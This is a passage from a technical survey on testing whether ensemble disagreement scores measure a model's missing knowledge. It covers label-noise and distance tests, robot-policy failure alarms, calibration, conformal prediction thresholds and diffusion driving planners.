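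The score that works best with one method of producing the spread can also be mediocre with another. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, compared ten scores for deciding which eye photographs a grading system should pass to a doctor. They measured how often the system graded a serious case as harmless among the photographs it kept, averaged over different numbers of photographs passed on. The best score with one approximation to the posterior averaged 0.285, but this rose to 0.419 with Monte Carlo dropout. Another score improved from 0.416 to 0.197 with the same change, while ordinary mutual information hardly changed (0.436 and 0.425).

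A stable order can still be the wrong one, as with small weight noise in the earlier linear example.

### 2. Separate output noise from differences between models

One test compares two disagreement scores. The first comes from running one network repeatedly with its weights fixed, changing only the random numbers that select its output. The second comes from keeping those random numbers fixed and changing only the weights, preferably by using separately trained networks. If both scores rank the inputs in nearly the same order, comparing networks adds little information beyond the first score.

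A close match does not prove that the score measures only chance, because missing knowledge can also make a single network's outputs vary more. Keller and colleagues saw this when they used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, as the policy (the model that chooses the actions) for a simulated robot arm. They trained it on 1,437 demonstrations, which covered 30 other tasks and three of the ten household tasks in the test. The movements sampled from one policy varied more on the seven tasks without demonstrations. Ranking the ten tasks by the entropy of these movements gave a correlation of 0.64 with ranking them by lack of demonstrations. After ten rounds of additional demonstrations, when every task had some, the correlation fell to 0.21. A score called velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which compares two separately trained policies, still reached 0.82. So the entropy of one policy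 could partly distinguish tasks with no training data from tasks with some, but it was a poor measure of which tasks lacked data once they all had some.

The second half of the test also depends on how much of the network varies between predictors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. It contains five predictors of the robot's next state, and their disagreement reduces the reward for a controller that trains inside the simulator. Each predictor shares 89% of its parameters with the others. In similar ensembles that Singh built, the squared error at a single step was 7.6 times what the predictors' spread implied, compared with 2.6 times for five fully separate predictors. The comparison uses only four independent stretches of data, and the separate predictors had 3.5 times as many parameters, so sharing may explain only part of the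 difference. Still, low disagreement between predictors like these may be mostly a result of the parameters they share.

### 3. Add relevant data

One way to test a disagreement score is to choose a group of inputs with high scores, add training examples of that kind, retrain the model and score the group again. As a control, the model is also retrained with the same number of examples of a different kind. If the score measures missing knowledge, it should fall mainly on inputs where the new examples are relevant. If it stays the same on those inputs, or falls equally on all inputs, that is evidence that it doesn't measure missing knowledge.

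*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) describes an experiment that first creates gaps in what a model knows. In one version, the training set of clothing pictures contains no bags, and all the trousers have random labels. The researchers later add the missing pictures or correct the labels, retrain, and check whether the test pictures with high scores are the ones whose predictions improve. Improved predictions are better evidence than a falling score because they do not depend on how the score is calculated.

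A simpler version of the test enlarges the whole training set. *JUCAL* (2026) reports that as the training set grew, an ensemble's epistemic estimate fell on all six datasets, and a smaller ensemble's fell on five of them. The aleatoric estimate usually didn't fall steadily, in contrast to Wimmer and colleagues' results on images. Because the researchers added data of every kind, the experiment can't show whether the score fell specifically on the inputs where the model had gained knowledge.

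Some researchers instead use the score to choose which training examples to add, and treat faster learning as confirmation that the score tracks missing knowledge. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. It compares each method's estimate with the true regret, which is how much worse the model's prediction is than the best possible one. In an age-estimation task, choosing examples by true regret worked better than choosing at random for all 14 methods. But for ten of them, choosing by the method's own epistemic or total estimate worked even better, although that estimate is by definition a less accurate measure of regret. On four of five image-classification datasets, choosing by true regret gave worse results, averaged over training, than choosing at random. Evidently, the examples that help a model learn fastest are not always those it knows least about.

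The main objection to this test is that the available data may not help. In Young's example with two regions, a correct score for B should stay high however many labels from A a developer adds. The test would wrongly reject that score and might accept one that fell for no good reason. The new data must therefore resemble the inputs in question, so developers can't run the test unless they can collect such data.

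Young proposes a statistical test of whether more data from the usual source can help at all. The hypothesis to reject is that such data contain no information about which candidate process is right. In that case, the mutual information cannot fall on average as the dataset grows. The tester generates m small datasets and m larger ones, calculates the exact mutual information for each, and rejects the hypothesis if the average falls by more than

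2 log M × √(log(2/α) / (2m))

where M is the number of candidate processes, α is the accepted chance of a false rejection, and the logarithms are natural. With two candidates, α at 5% and 8,000 datasets of each size, the threshold is 0.021 nats. Young ran the test ten times on a problem where ordinary data could not distinguish two kinds of curve, and it never rejected the hypothesis. In ten runs on a problem where the data could distinguish them, the average fell by about 0.036 nats and the test rejected the hypothesis every time.

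A rejection shows that ordinary data can remove some of the uncertainty, but the test may fail to reject even when they can, because the fall in mutual information may be too small or too slow to detect. By the formula, detecting a fall of 0.005 nats would take about 142,000 datasets of each size. The test can also miss a fall because of the sizes chosen. In another of Young's examples, the mutual information rose until there were about 12 training points and then declined, so comparing 2 points with 12 would have missed the decline.

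The calculation also requires a list of the candidate processes, which a developer has for an artificial problem but not for a deployed network. Ensemble disagreement can't replace the calculation, because it can collapse during training while the true value stays the same. Young's test can therefore show whether adding ordinary data is a fair test in an artificial problem, but it doesn't directly test a deployed model's score.

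### 4. Add label noise

One test is to replace some of the training labels at random, retrain, and score the same clean test inputs as before. The within-model term should rise. Researchers usually expect the between-model term to stay level, but whether that is correct depends on how they measure the term.

If a model estimates the chance p of "yes" from n labels, the variance of its estimate is p(1 − p)/n. Jain and Bates's approximation for mutual information, I ≈ V/(2p(1 − p)), then gives I ≈ 1/(2n), which does not depend on p. With 100 labels, noise that moves p from 95% to 75% nearly quadruples the variance, from 0.00048 to 0.0019, but leaves the mutual information at about 0.005 nats. The test is therefore fairer to scores that use mutual information, because noisy labels make p harder to estimate and a rise in variance may be correct.

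Toure and Stephens replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels in two image datasets. They then calculated

R = percentage change in the epistemic score / percentage change in the aleatoric score

An R of 0 means the noise left the average epistemic score unchanged, and an R of 1 means both scores changed by the same percentage. The paper treats values above 0.3 as a sign of substantial contamination. The table gives the absolute value of R for mutual information.

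| Labels replaced | Clothing, whole network Bayesian | Photographs, whole network Bayesian | Photographs, only the last part Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.830 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.737 |

"Bayesian" here means that training produced an approximate posterior over the weights. For the last column, the researchers froze a pretrained network and learned a posterior only for the layers they added to it. They used the same photographs and formula as in the previous column, but R was at least 37 times larger. Developers often add uncertainty estimates to pretrained models this way because it takes less computation, so they have a particular reason to run this test.

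A low R is only partial evidence that a score tracks missing knowledge, because R averages over the test set and a score that gave every input the same value would have an R of 0. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses a more demanding design that changes where the noise is high while keeping the average noise the same, so one can check each estimate region by region.

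For models that learn from examples in their prompt, the noise can be added to those examples. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), this raised both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimates, and the epistemic estimate rose more with one approximation to the posterior than with another. Some increase in the epistemic estimate is reasonable, since corrupted examples make the underlying rule harder to infer, but the difference between the approximations comes from the method.

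### 5. Move away from the training data in steps

One way to test a disagreement score is to sort test inputs into several groups by their distance from the training data, then record each group's average score, average error and rank correlation between score and error. The score has failed if its average stays level while the average error grows with distance, or if higher scores no longer tend to go with larger errors within a group.

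A test that leaves one region out of the training data should keep the total number of training examples fixed, because otherwise a change in the score might only reflect a smaller training set. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* divides each dataset into five shells around its centre, and one scenario leaves out the outermost shell but trains on the same total number of examples. Epistemic uncertainty should then rise in that shell, while the true noise at each point stays the same.

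*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on distance from the training data. The study used world models, which predict how a situation will change after a series of actions, for a simulated running robot. Five predictors differed only in their training seed. When the robot's actions came from a policy for the task, and so stayed close to the training data, the rank correlation between the predictors' disagreement and their error was 0.678. With random actions, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero (0.027, 95% interval −0.029 to 0.080).

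Vakalis then varied the starting situation and the planned actions separately, each at four levels of departure from the training data. The correlation weakened as either one moved further away. This is a serious limitation for a planner that uses disagreement to avoid unreliable predictions, because a planner tries unusual actions. The predicted futures also varied less than the real ones and moved towards the training data. This could make the predictors agree on a familiar outcome that does not happen, although Vakalis does not establish that this weakened the correlation.

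A score that rises steadily with distance from the training data may still be a poor guide to risk. Keller and colleagues found that mild noise in the robot's camera images could raise a score meant to detect unfamiliar images without making the robot less successful. The test also covers only the kinds of departure from the training data that its designers thought to include.

### 6. Control for difficulty and time step

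Errors in a forecast usually grow with each step, and so does disagreement. The two can therefore be strongly correlated even if disagreement carries no more information than the step number. To test for this, researchers can compare predictions at the same step and of similar difficulty, and measure how well the step number alone ranks the errors. The score fails the test if the correlation disappears or if the step number ranks the errors just as well.

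Singh ran these checks on the robot simulator's released model, using ten 20-second recordings divided into 20 separate stretches. For forecasts of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Disagreement ranked errors better than the step counter at every forecast length of 8 steps or more. It also beat another readily available signal, the size of the predicted movement, by 0.28 on shorter stretches of data.

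Singh used ordinary linear correlation to check whether other factors explained the link between disagreement and error in the longest forecasts, of 368 steps. The correlation was 0.605, and 0.596 after controlling for the step number. Controlling for both the step and the stretch of data, since some stretches are harder to predict than others, reduced it to 0.419 (95% interval 0.318 to 0.576). Differences in difficulty therefore explained part of the correlation, but much of it remained.

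The same score was far too small. If the spread between the predictors matched the standard deviation of normally distributed errors, about 68% of errors would be smaller than the spread. At 100 steps, only 4.6% were. One reason is that the released software feeds the average of the five predictions back to all five predictors at each step, so their differences cannot build up as the errors do. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, the share rose to 33%. Reaching 68% with the original software would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368, so no single correction factor works.

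No file lists the released model's training data, so it may have trained on these recordings. Singh also trained new models and tested them on recordings excluded from their training. Disagreement again beat the step counter at all four forecast lengths. All the data come from one robot with one gait.

In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a student will answer the next maths question correctly. They used Monte Carlo dropout to measure the variance of each prediction and passed the 20% with the highest variance to a teacher. Those predictions were wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as the rest. Question difficulty alone does not explain this result, because when the researchers divided the questions into four groups by difficulty, the ratio was above 1 in every group and reached 2.3 to 2.5 in the hardest.

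Chance may still explain much of the link between disagreement and error. As in the earlier yes/no classifier, the same small disturbance moves a probability near 50% much more than one near 0% or 100%. Predictions near 50% are also wrong most often, even when the probabilities are exactly right. Comparing only predictions with similar probabilities would control for this.

Mitton and colleagues also found that question difficulty, student ability and similar features explained at most 23% of the variation in their epistemic score. They attribute the remaining 77% or more to the model's own epistemic uncertainty. This does not follow, because those features would explain none of the variation in a score made of random numbers either.

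### 7. Compare with distance from the training data

A developer can measure how unfamiliar an input is to a single model by computing the distance between the model's internal signals for that input and its signals for the training examples. If this distance works as well as an ensemble's disagreement in every test, the disagreement provides no evidence beyond unfamiliarity. The ensemble may still respond to missing knowledge, but the developer has little reason to use the ensemble.

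Keller and colleagues built such a measure for the robot arm, which they call a kernel-variance head. The software stores the model's internal signals z for the starting observation of each training demonstration. It measures the similarity of two observations as

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²))

which is 1 for identical signals and close to 0 for very different ones. The score of a new observation is

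u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

where Z contains the stored signals, K contains their similarities to each other, and λ is a small constant. This is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process. With one stored observation, it simplifies to 1 − k²/(1 + λ), so at a λ of 0.001 the score is about 0.001 for an identical observation, 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5, and nearly 1 for a very different one. The developer has to choose ℓ, which fixes how quickly similarity falls with distance, so this score also depends on a setting.

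The formula contains no actions or outcomes. Storing a new demonstration lowers the score for that observation even if the policy has not learned to perform the task, so the measure is guaranteed to pass the test of adding relevant data. It measures how well the demonstrations cover a situation, and a policy can still fail in a situation they cover.

The researchers tried two versions, a context head that reads the signals combining the images, the instruction and the robot's state, and a decoder head that reads signals close to the final movements. They compared both with VFD, the two-policy score, using three training runs. As a reference, they also ranked the tasks by how few demonstrations each had.

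| Score | Rank correlation with task failure | Handing over, all situations | Handing over, within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-policy disagreement (VFD) | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Context head | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Decoder head | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Number of demonstrations | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0 |

The last two columns show how much the robot gained when a stronger policy took over in the situations with the highest scores. A gain of 0 equals that from choosing situations at random, and 1 equals that from the best possible choice in hindsight. The within-task results were measured after ten rounds of extra demonstrations, and the other columns average the results from before and after those rounds.

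One policy with a kernel-variance head did about as well as two policies, and so did the number of demonstrations, even though that number contains no information about the particular situation. Before the extra demonstrations, the robot almost always failed at the seven unfamiliar tasks and succeeded in 70% to 88% of its attempts at the three familiar ones. Differences between tasks explained 71% to 76% of the variance in its results, while repeatable differences between situations within a task explained only 3% to 7%. The usual benchmark therefore mainly rewards a score for telling tasks apart.

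This test is weak for finer distinctions. After the extra demonstrations, 44% of the variance came from differences between repeated attempts at the same situation. Even ranking situations by the stronger policy's observed advantage in one attempt scored only 0.27 when the researchers checked it on other attempts. The context head and VFD had a rank correlation of 0.81 across all situations at the start, but only 0.25 to 0.27 within tasks. The results were too noisy to show which was more useful.

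To get a clearer answer, Keller and colleagues trained new policies on all ten tasks and then altered the situations, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist. With the camera blacked out, the stronger policy succeeded in 50% of attempts, while the original policy always failed. The gains from handing over within a task now reached 0.46 for the decoder head and 0.40 for both VFD and the context head. Because the stronger policy had trained with such alterations, the experiment can't show whether any of the scores would help with a kind of failure nobody had prepared for.

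A distance measure also misses some changes to the observations, depending on which signals it uses. When the researchers gave the policy a position for the robot's hand that was 3 cm off, the context head separated altered from unaltered observations with an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing. VFD scored 0.62, and a separate head that used only the robot's state scored 1.00.

The heads also helped choose new demonstrations. After 75 requests, the robot succeeded in 65.7% of attempts with the context head, 61.9% with VFD and 54.7% with random choice. The context head never selected the same demonstration twice, which may explain some of its lead over VFD. Three training runs are also too few to establish a consistent difference. The context head's calculations took about 15 minutes of GPU time in total, compared with about 15 hours for VFD.

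Vakalis got a different result with world models. In three models of a type not used to develop the method, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.776 with error, compared with 0.521 for distance from the training data. Averaging the two gave 0.756, slightly worse than disagreement alone. In three models of another type, the correlations were 0.417 for disagreement, 0.140 for distance and 0.388 for the average. Keller and colleagues' first comparison included tasks with no demonstrations, which favours a measure of coverage, whereas Vakalis ranked prediction errors within one task. A developer therefore has to compare the measures on the system and the kind of error that matter to her.

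| Test | Result that counts against the score | Verdict in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Change the noise scale | The inputs change order | Lee and Har: failed at high weight noise |
| Separate output noise from model differences | Both give the same order | Keller and colleagues: passed, as two policies tracked coverage better than one |
| Add relevant data | No fall where the data are relevant | *JUCAL*: fell overall, with no check of where |
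| Add label noise | Mutual information rises with the noise | Toure and Stephens: passed with a fully Bayesian network, failed with a frozen one |
| Move away in steps | The score stops ranking errors | Vakalis: passed near the training data, failed with random actions |
| Control for difficulty and time step | The correlation with error disappears | Singh: passed on ranking, though the scale was wrong |
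| Compare with distance from the data | Distance works as well | Keller and colleagues: failed; Vakalis: passed |

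## Calibrating the score and setting an alarm threshold

After choosing a score, a developer still has to decide which value should stop the robot or call a person. It is easy to confuse how well the score ranks the cases, which AUROC measures, with how well it is calibrated or whether it measures what it is supposed to measure, such as missing knowledge.

Suppose a robot attempts an easy task 50 times and a hard task 50 times. It succeeds in 90% of the easy attempts and 50% of the hard ones. The table compares three ways of forecasting success.

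| Forecast for the easy and the hard task | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% and 50% | 0.74 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 99% and 95% | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, across groups of similar forecasts, between a group's average forecast and its success rate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a term that shrinks as the forecasts separate successes from failures. They also point out that a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated, like the one in the first row. The last forecast ranks the attempts as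 well as the second does, but its Brier score is worse than the constant's. For numerical predictions, the usual check on calibration is interval coverage, the share of 90% intervals that contain the true value.

These numbers don't show why the robot fails half its attempts at the hard task. The object may slip at random, or the robot may have had too few demonstrations, and the table would be the same in both cases.

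### When a constant factor matters

Multiplying every score by the same positive constant c preserves the order of the cases, so the AUROC doesn't change. The alarms don't change either if the developer fits the threshold afterwards, because a score s exceeds a threshold t exactly when cs exceeds ct, and the fitted threshold is also multiplied by c. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes the same point about any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. A system that answers only the 80% of cases with the best scores still answers the same cases after such a transformation.

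An arbitrary noise scale is therefore harmless for alarms within one fixed configuration if changing it only rescales the scores. This is true of small weight noise, but may not be true of sampling temperature or large weight noise, because changing them can reorder the cases.

The factor does matter when a developer keeps using a threshold after the configuration changes. Suppose a developer fits a variance threshold of 0.02, and a software update then doubles the weight noise. Every variance becomes four times as large, so the old threshold flags every case that used to score above 0.005. A different model or camera can also change the typical size of the scores, so a score of 0.03 on one system may indicate more danger than 0.3 on another.

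Adding the score to other risks causes a similar problem. Suppose a robot is choosing between two grasps. The first has a disagreement score of 0.1 and an estimated 0.5 chance of dropping the object, and the second has a score of 0.3 and an estimated 0.2 chance. The robot picks the grasp with the lower sum, which is the second, at 0.5 against 0.6. If someone doubles the disagreement scores, the sums become 0.7 for the first grasp and 0.8 for the second, so the robot picks the first.

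### Rescaling on held-out data

Developers can replace an arbitrary scale with one fitted to observed errors. For classifiers, the most common method is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature T, as in output sampling, but fits T to make the correct answers in a held-out set as probable as possible. If a classifier assigns its answers 99% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, the fitted T is usually above 1, which lowers the confidence.

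With more than two possible answers, changing the temperature can also reorder the cases, but usually only slightly. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks of different sizes on photographs in 100 categories. They measured how far each fell short of an ideal ordering, which would reject every mistake before any correct answer. Temperature scaling improved the expected calibration error of all three but barely changed this shortfall. Combining five separately trained networks reduced it the most, because averaging their predictions reorders the cases. They also suggest checking whether a second model can predict the first model's mistakes better than the first model's own confidence does. If it can, a better ranking is possible.

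For numerical predictions, a developer can use variance scaling. She divides each squared error in the held-out set by the variance the model reported for that case, averages the results, and multiplies later variances by this average. If the errors are typically three times the reported standard deviation, the average is about 9. Doubling the noise scale would quadruple the reported variances and divide the average by four, so the final variances would stay the same.

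However, the same factor has to suit every case, and Singh's robot simulator would have needed very different factors for short and long forecasts. Rescaling also changes what the number measures. The held-out errors include those due to chance and those that all the models share, so the rescaled spread estimates the size of the error whatever its cause. It would therefore be wrong to call it "epistemic", even if that term was accurate for the original spread.

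### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces intervals or sets of answers with a stated error rate. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, and it builds on existing predictions instead of replacing them. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, reserves some cases for calibration that the model has not trained on. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the steps. For a numerical prediction f(x) with a spread u(x), they are:

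1. For each of the n calibration cases, calculate s = |y − f(x)| / u(x), where y is the true value.
2. Choose an error rate α and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Sort the values of s and call the k-th smallest q.
4. For a new case, report the interval f(x) ± q × u(x).

With 19 calibration cases and α at 10%, k is 18. If q, the 18th smallest value of s, is 3, a new case with a spread of 0.5 gets an interval of ±1.5. If doubling the noise scale doubles every spread, every s halves, q becomes 1.5, and the new case, whose spread is now 1, still gets ±1.5. Angelopoulos and Bates treat the variance from an ensemble, dropout, altered inputs and a generator's starting noise in the same way.

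The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case's s is then equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. In 18 of them, s is no larger than q, so the interval contains the true value with 90% probability.

This argument holds even if u(x) measures nothing. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the guarantee for scores that contain random numbers, and *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) proves it when the software draws the noise the same way for the calibration cases and the new case. A developer who changes the dropout rate after calibration therefore loses the guarantee until she recalibrates.

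The guarantee holds even if the score is random. Suppose software gives each of ten possible labels a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the labels with numbers below a threshold of about 0.9. The set contains the correct label 90% of the time, but it contains nine of the ten labels on average. Angelopoulos and Bates say that the guarantee always holds but that the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the score.

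Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, warns against treating coverage alone as evidence of a good method, and quotes Benjamin Recht's remark that it "almost invites you to use garbage prediction functions". He mainly criticizes the version that leaves out u(x) and gives every case an interval of the same width. Suppose errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the easy half of the inputs and 3 for the hard half. An interval of ±3.85 covers 90% of all cases, but it covers nearly 100% of the easy ones and only 80% of the hard ones. If u(x) is three times as large for the hard inputs, the intervals become about ±1.6 for the easy half and ±4.9 for the hard half, and they cover 90% of the cases in each.

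A disagreement score can help in this way if it is larger where the errors are larger. Cotton proves that using one error distribution for every input increases logarithmic loss by the mutual information between the error and the input. More calibration data cannot reduce this extra loss. He accepts that conformal prediction is often ideal when the user needs coverage, for example when a system decides which cases to answer.

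### A threshold for a robot's alarm

Lee and Har set the threshold for their weight-noise alarm by the same method. They calibrated only on the highest score from each successful attempt, with α at 5%. For the simulated tasks they had 50 successes, so k was 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, rounded up to 49, and the threshold was the 49th smallest score. For the real arm they had 20 successes, so k was 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, rounded up to 20, and the threshold was the largest score. With 18 successes or fewer, k would exceed the number of scores and the alarm could never sound.

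The guarantee is that a new successful attempt under the same conditions triggers a false alarm at most 5% of the time. It does not cover how many failures the alarm detects. An alarm based on pure noise would also meet the guarantee, but would detect only about 4% or 5% of failures.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula by Vovk for how much the true rate varies from one calibration set to another. The formula gives the following results for Lee and Har's numbers.

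| Successful attempts used | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 36% | 12% |
| 50 | 3.9% | 28% | 3% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually gives true coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. Collecting 1,000 successful attempts with a real robot would take far longer than collecting 20.

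Lee and Har then applied the simulation thresholds, unchanged, to the 12 suites with altered tasks, although they acknowledge that the guarantee does not extend to those suites. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so guessing scores 0.5. Weight noise averaged 0.760, compared with 0.712 for the variance of sampled movements and 0.706 for Action Conditional Entropy. Weight noise scored only 0.613 in its worst suite, where the researchers had moved the objects.

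The false-alarm rate in that suite must have been well above the calibrated limit of 5%. The researchers mark every result in which either the share of failures detected or the share of successes that raised no alarm is below 40%, and this result is unmarked. The two shares add up to 122.6%, so if the alarm detected at least 40% of failures, at most 83% of successes raised no alarm. At least 17% of successes therefore triggered a false alarm.

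A good ranking did not prevent such problems. Another detector in the study measures how far the model's internal signals are from those of successful attempts. In one suite with altered surroundings, its AUROC was 0.948 but its balanced accuracy was only 0.682. At that AUROC, some threshold must reach a balanced accuracy of at least 0.83, so the old threshold was in the wrong place. On the real arm with the black cup, weight noise reached 0.825, and the best detector, which does not use disagreement, reached 0.908.

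### When new cases differ in kind

The argument about ranks fails when the new case comes from a different source, because its score is no longer equally likely to take every rank. A change in the mix of cases can be enough to cause this failure. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population, with intervals that always contain the true value for the first group and never for the second. Overall coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. If the second group grows to half of all cases, coverage drops to 50%, although nothing has changed within either group.

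Some versions of conformal prediction address this by giving more weight to calibration cases from the growing group. A developer can do this only if she knows how the mix has changed and already has calibration cases from that group. If everyone in the calibration set used green cups, she cannot use weighting to learn how the scores behave with black cups.

Adaptive versions instead adjust the threshold as results arrive. For a robot's alarm, the software could keep a working false-alarm rate a, set the threshold that would give this rate on recent successes, and update it after every success:

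new a = a + γ(0.05 − e)

Here e is 1 if the alarm sounded and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. A false alarm lowers a, which raises the threshold. If a reaches 0 or less, the software turns the alarm off until a is positive again. Adding up the updates shows that, with γ at 0.01 and a starting at 5%, the number of false alarms can never exceed 5% of successes by more than about six. After 1,000 successes, the overall false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5.6%, however much conditions have changed.

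This guarantee covers only the long-run average. The software could meet it by staying silent during a dangerous week and sounding too many alarms in a safe one. The software also needs data on which alarms were false, but if an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the attempt would have succeeded.

### Estimating success during a task

A robot's alarm has to work before the outcome is known. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore trained predictors to estimate, at every step, the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. They show that the estimate with the lowest Brier score is a value function, the reinforcement learning term for the expected final result given everything observed so far. This let them use temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate value functions.

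Ordinary training compares the estimate at every step with the final outcome, which is 0 or 1. Temporal-difference training compares it with the estimate at the next step, and only the last estimate with the outcome:

loss = Σ (f_t − f_{t+1})² + (f_T − y)²

Here f_t is the estimate at step t, T is the last step, and y is the outcome. Suppose the estimate is 60% and falls to 30% after the object slips. Training then pulls the earlier estimate towards 30%, even if the robot recovers in that attempt. The 30% reflects many similar attempts, so it is a less noisy target than a single outcome.

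Training on outcomes matters because uncertainty about an action may not affect whether the robot completes the task. If the human demonstrators opened and closed an empty gripper at random, the robot will be uncertain about the gripper while it moves, but it can still succeed whether the gripper is open or closed at that point. The table shows results for OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on tasks that the researchers excluded from the predictors' training.

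| Basis of the estimate | Brier score, simulation | AUROC, simulation | Brier score, real arm | AUROC, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average of action entropy, no training on outcomes | 0.273 | 0.481 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Action probabilities, ordinary training | 0.206 | 0.723 | 0.344 | 0.671 |
| Action probabilities, temporal-difference training | 0.197 | 0.727 | 0.192 | 0.730 |
| Internal signals, temporal-difference training | 0.218 | 0.651 | 0.153 | 0.708 |

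The untrained entropy had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. After training, the single-step action probabilities did at least as well as the model's internal signals in simulation, although earlier work had found them insufficient. The result is weaker on real robots. On this arm, another predictor that used internal signals reached an AUROC of 0.832. On a second arm with a different model, temporal-difference training gave 0.574 with action probabilities and 0.684 with internal signals.

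The calibration did not carry over to new settings either. When the researchers applied the predictor from the simulation to the real arm without new outcome data, its AUROC was 0.537 and its Brier score was 0.413. Predicting a 50% chance every time would have given a better Brier score, 0.25.

*GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach and scores the whole path, because a navigating robot can be confident at every step while it moves back and forth without getting closer to its goal. The score, which measures progress towards the goal, ranked 300 simulated attempts almost perfectly. However, it includes the final distance to the goal, and the paper defines success as ending within one metre of the goal. The outcome is therefore partly built into the score, so the result is weak evidence that the score would give a warning in time.

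### When a reliable error probability is enough

The action probabilities in these experiments come from one fixed set of weights, so they contain no between-model term. Many users would reply that this doesn't matter. If an undetected error costs $1,000 and a human check costs $50, checking is worthwhile whenever the probability of an error exceeds 5%, whether the error comes from chance or from missing knowledge.

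This reply is right if the check would catch the error, the new cases resemble the calibration cases, and somebody keeps recording outcomes to confirm that they still do. The probability must also be reliable for the cases where errors do the most harm, which reliability on average doesn't guarantee. Under these conditions, a developer can use a disagreement score as one input to a calibrated error estimate without having to settle what the score measures.

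She needs more than the calibrated forecast when her decision depends on why the task is hard. The forecast for the robot's hard task is 50% whether the cause is a slippery object, which may call for a better gripper, or a lack of demonstrations, which may call for collecting more.

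## Using disagreement in automated driving

An automated vehicle has a fraction of a second to respond to a doubtful plan, and the right response can depend on why its candidate plans differ. Many recent driving networks can produce dozens of candidates for one scene, so their spread is easy to measure. Developers wanted several candidates mainly because traffic often allows more than one good manoeuvre. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a turn across oncoming traffic without a dedicated signal, where a vehicle may wait, creep forward or go. A network trained to output a single path can end up averaging these choices.

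Researchers were using disagreement to make driving safer before these planners existed. In 2020, Michelmore and colleagues used the uncertainty of approximately Bayesian driving networks to help avoid collisions in a simulator. The same year, Filos and colleagues had several separately trained models score each candidate path and chose the path whose worst score was best. Many current planners instead draw all their candidates from one network, so the candidates differ only because of injected noise.

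### Where the noise enters a planner

A diffusion planner starts from random noise and refines it into a path in several steps. The developer can also add random noise at each step. The planner in *DiffusionDriveV2* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a setting that controls this added noise.

This planner starts from anchors, which are typical paths its developers found by grouping recorded expert drives. Each anchor represents an intention, such as turning left or overtaking. The software adds a little noise to every anchor and refines the results in steps. At each step, it draws the next version of the path from a normal distribution with variance η(1 − α_t), where the noise schedule fixes α_t. Zou and colleagues set η to 1 in training so that the planner tries out new paths and learns from rewards and penalties. They set it to 0 for evaluation, so the only randomness left is the noise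 added to the anchors. Measuring the spread with η at 1 would therefore give a larger number from the same weights and camera images.

The training noise also stretches or shrinks the whole path by a random percentage. With a standard deviation of 5%, a point 10 metres ahead would typically move by half a metre, and a point 40 metres ahead by 2 metres. A spread measured with this noise would tend to be larger at higher speeds because the path is longer, regardless of the network's uncertainty about the scene.

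Flow matching usually draws random numbers only at the start of generation. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the method in Alpamayo, a family of driving models from Nvidia that write a short explanation before they plan. In training, the software mixes random noise ε with a recorded action a to get z = (1 − t)ε + ta, and the network learns the direction a − ε from the noise to the action. In use, the network starts from new noise and follows the directions it learned.

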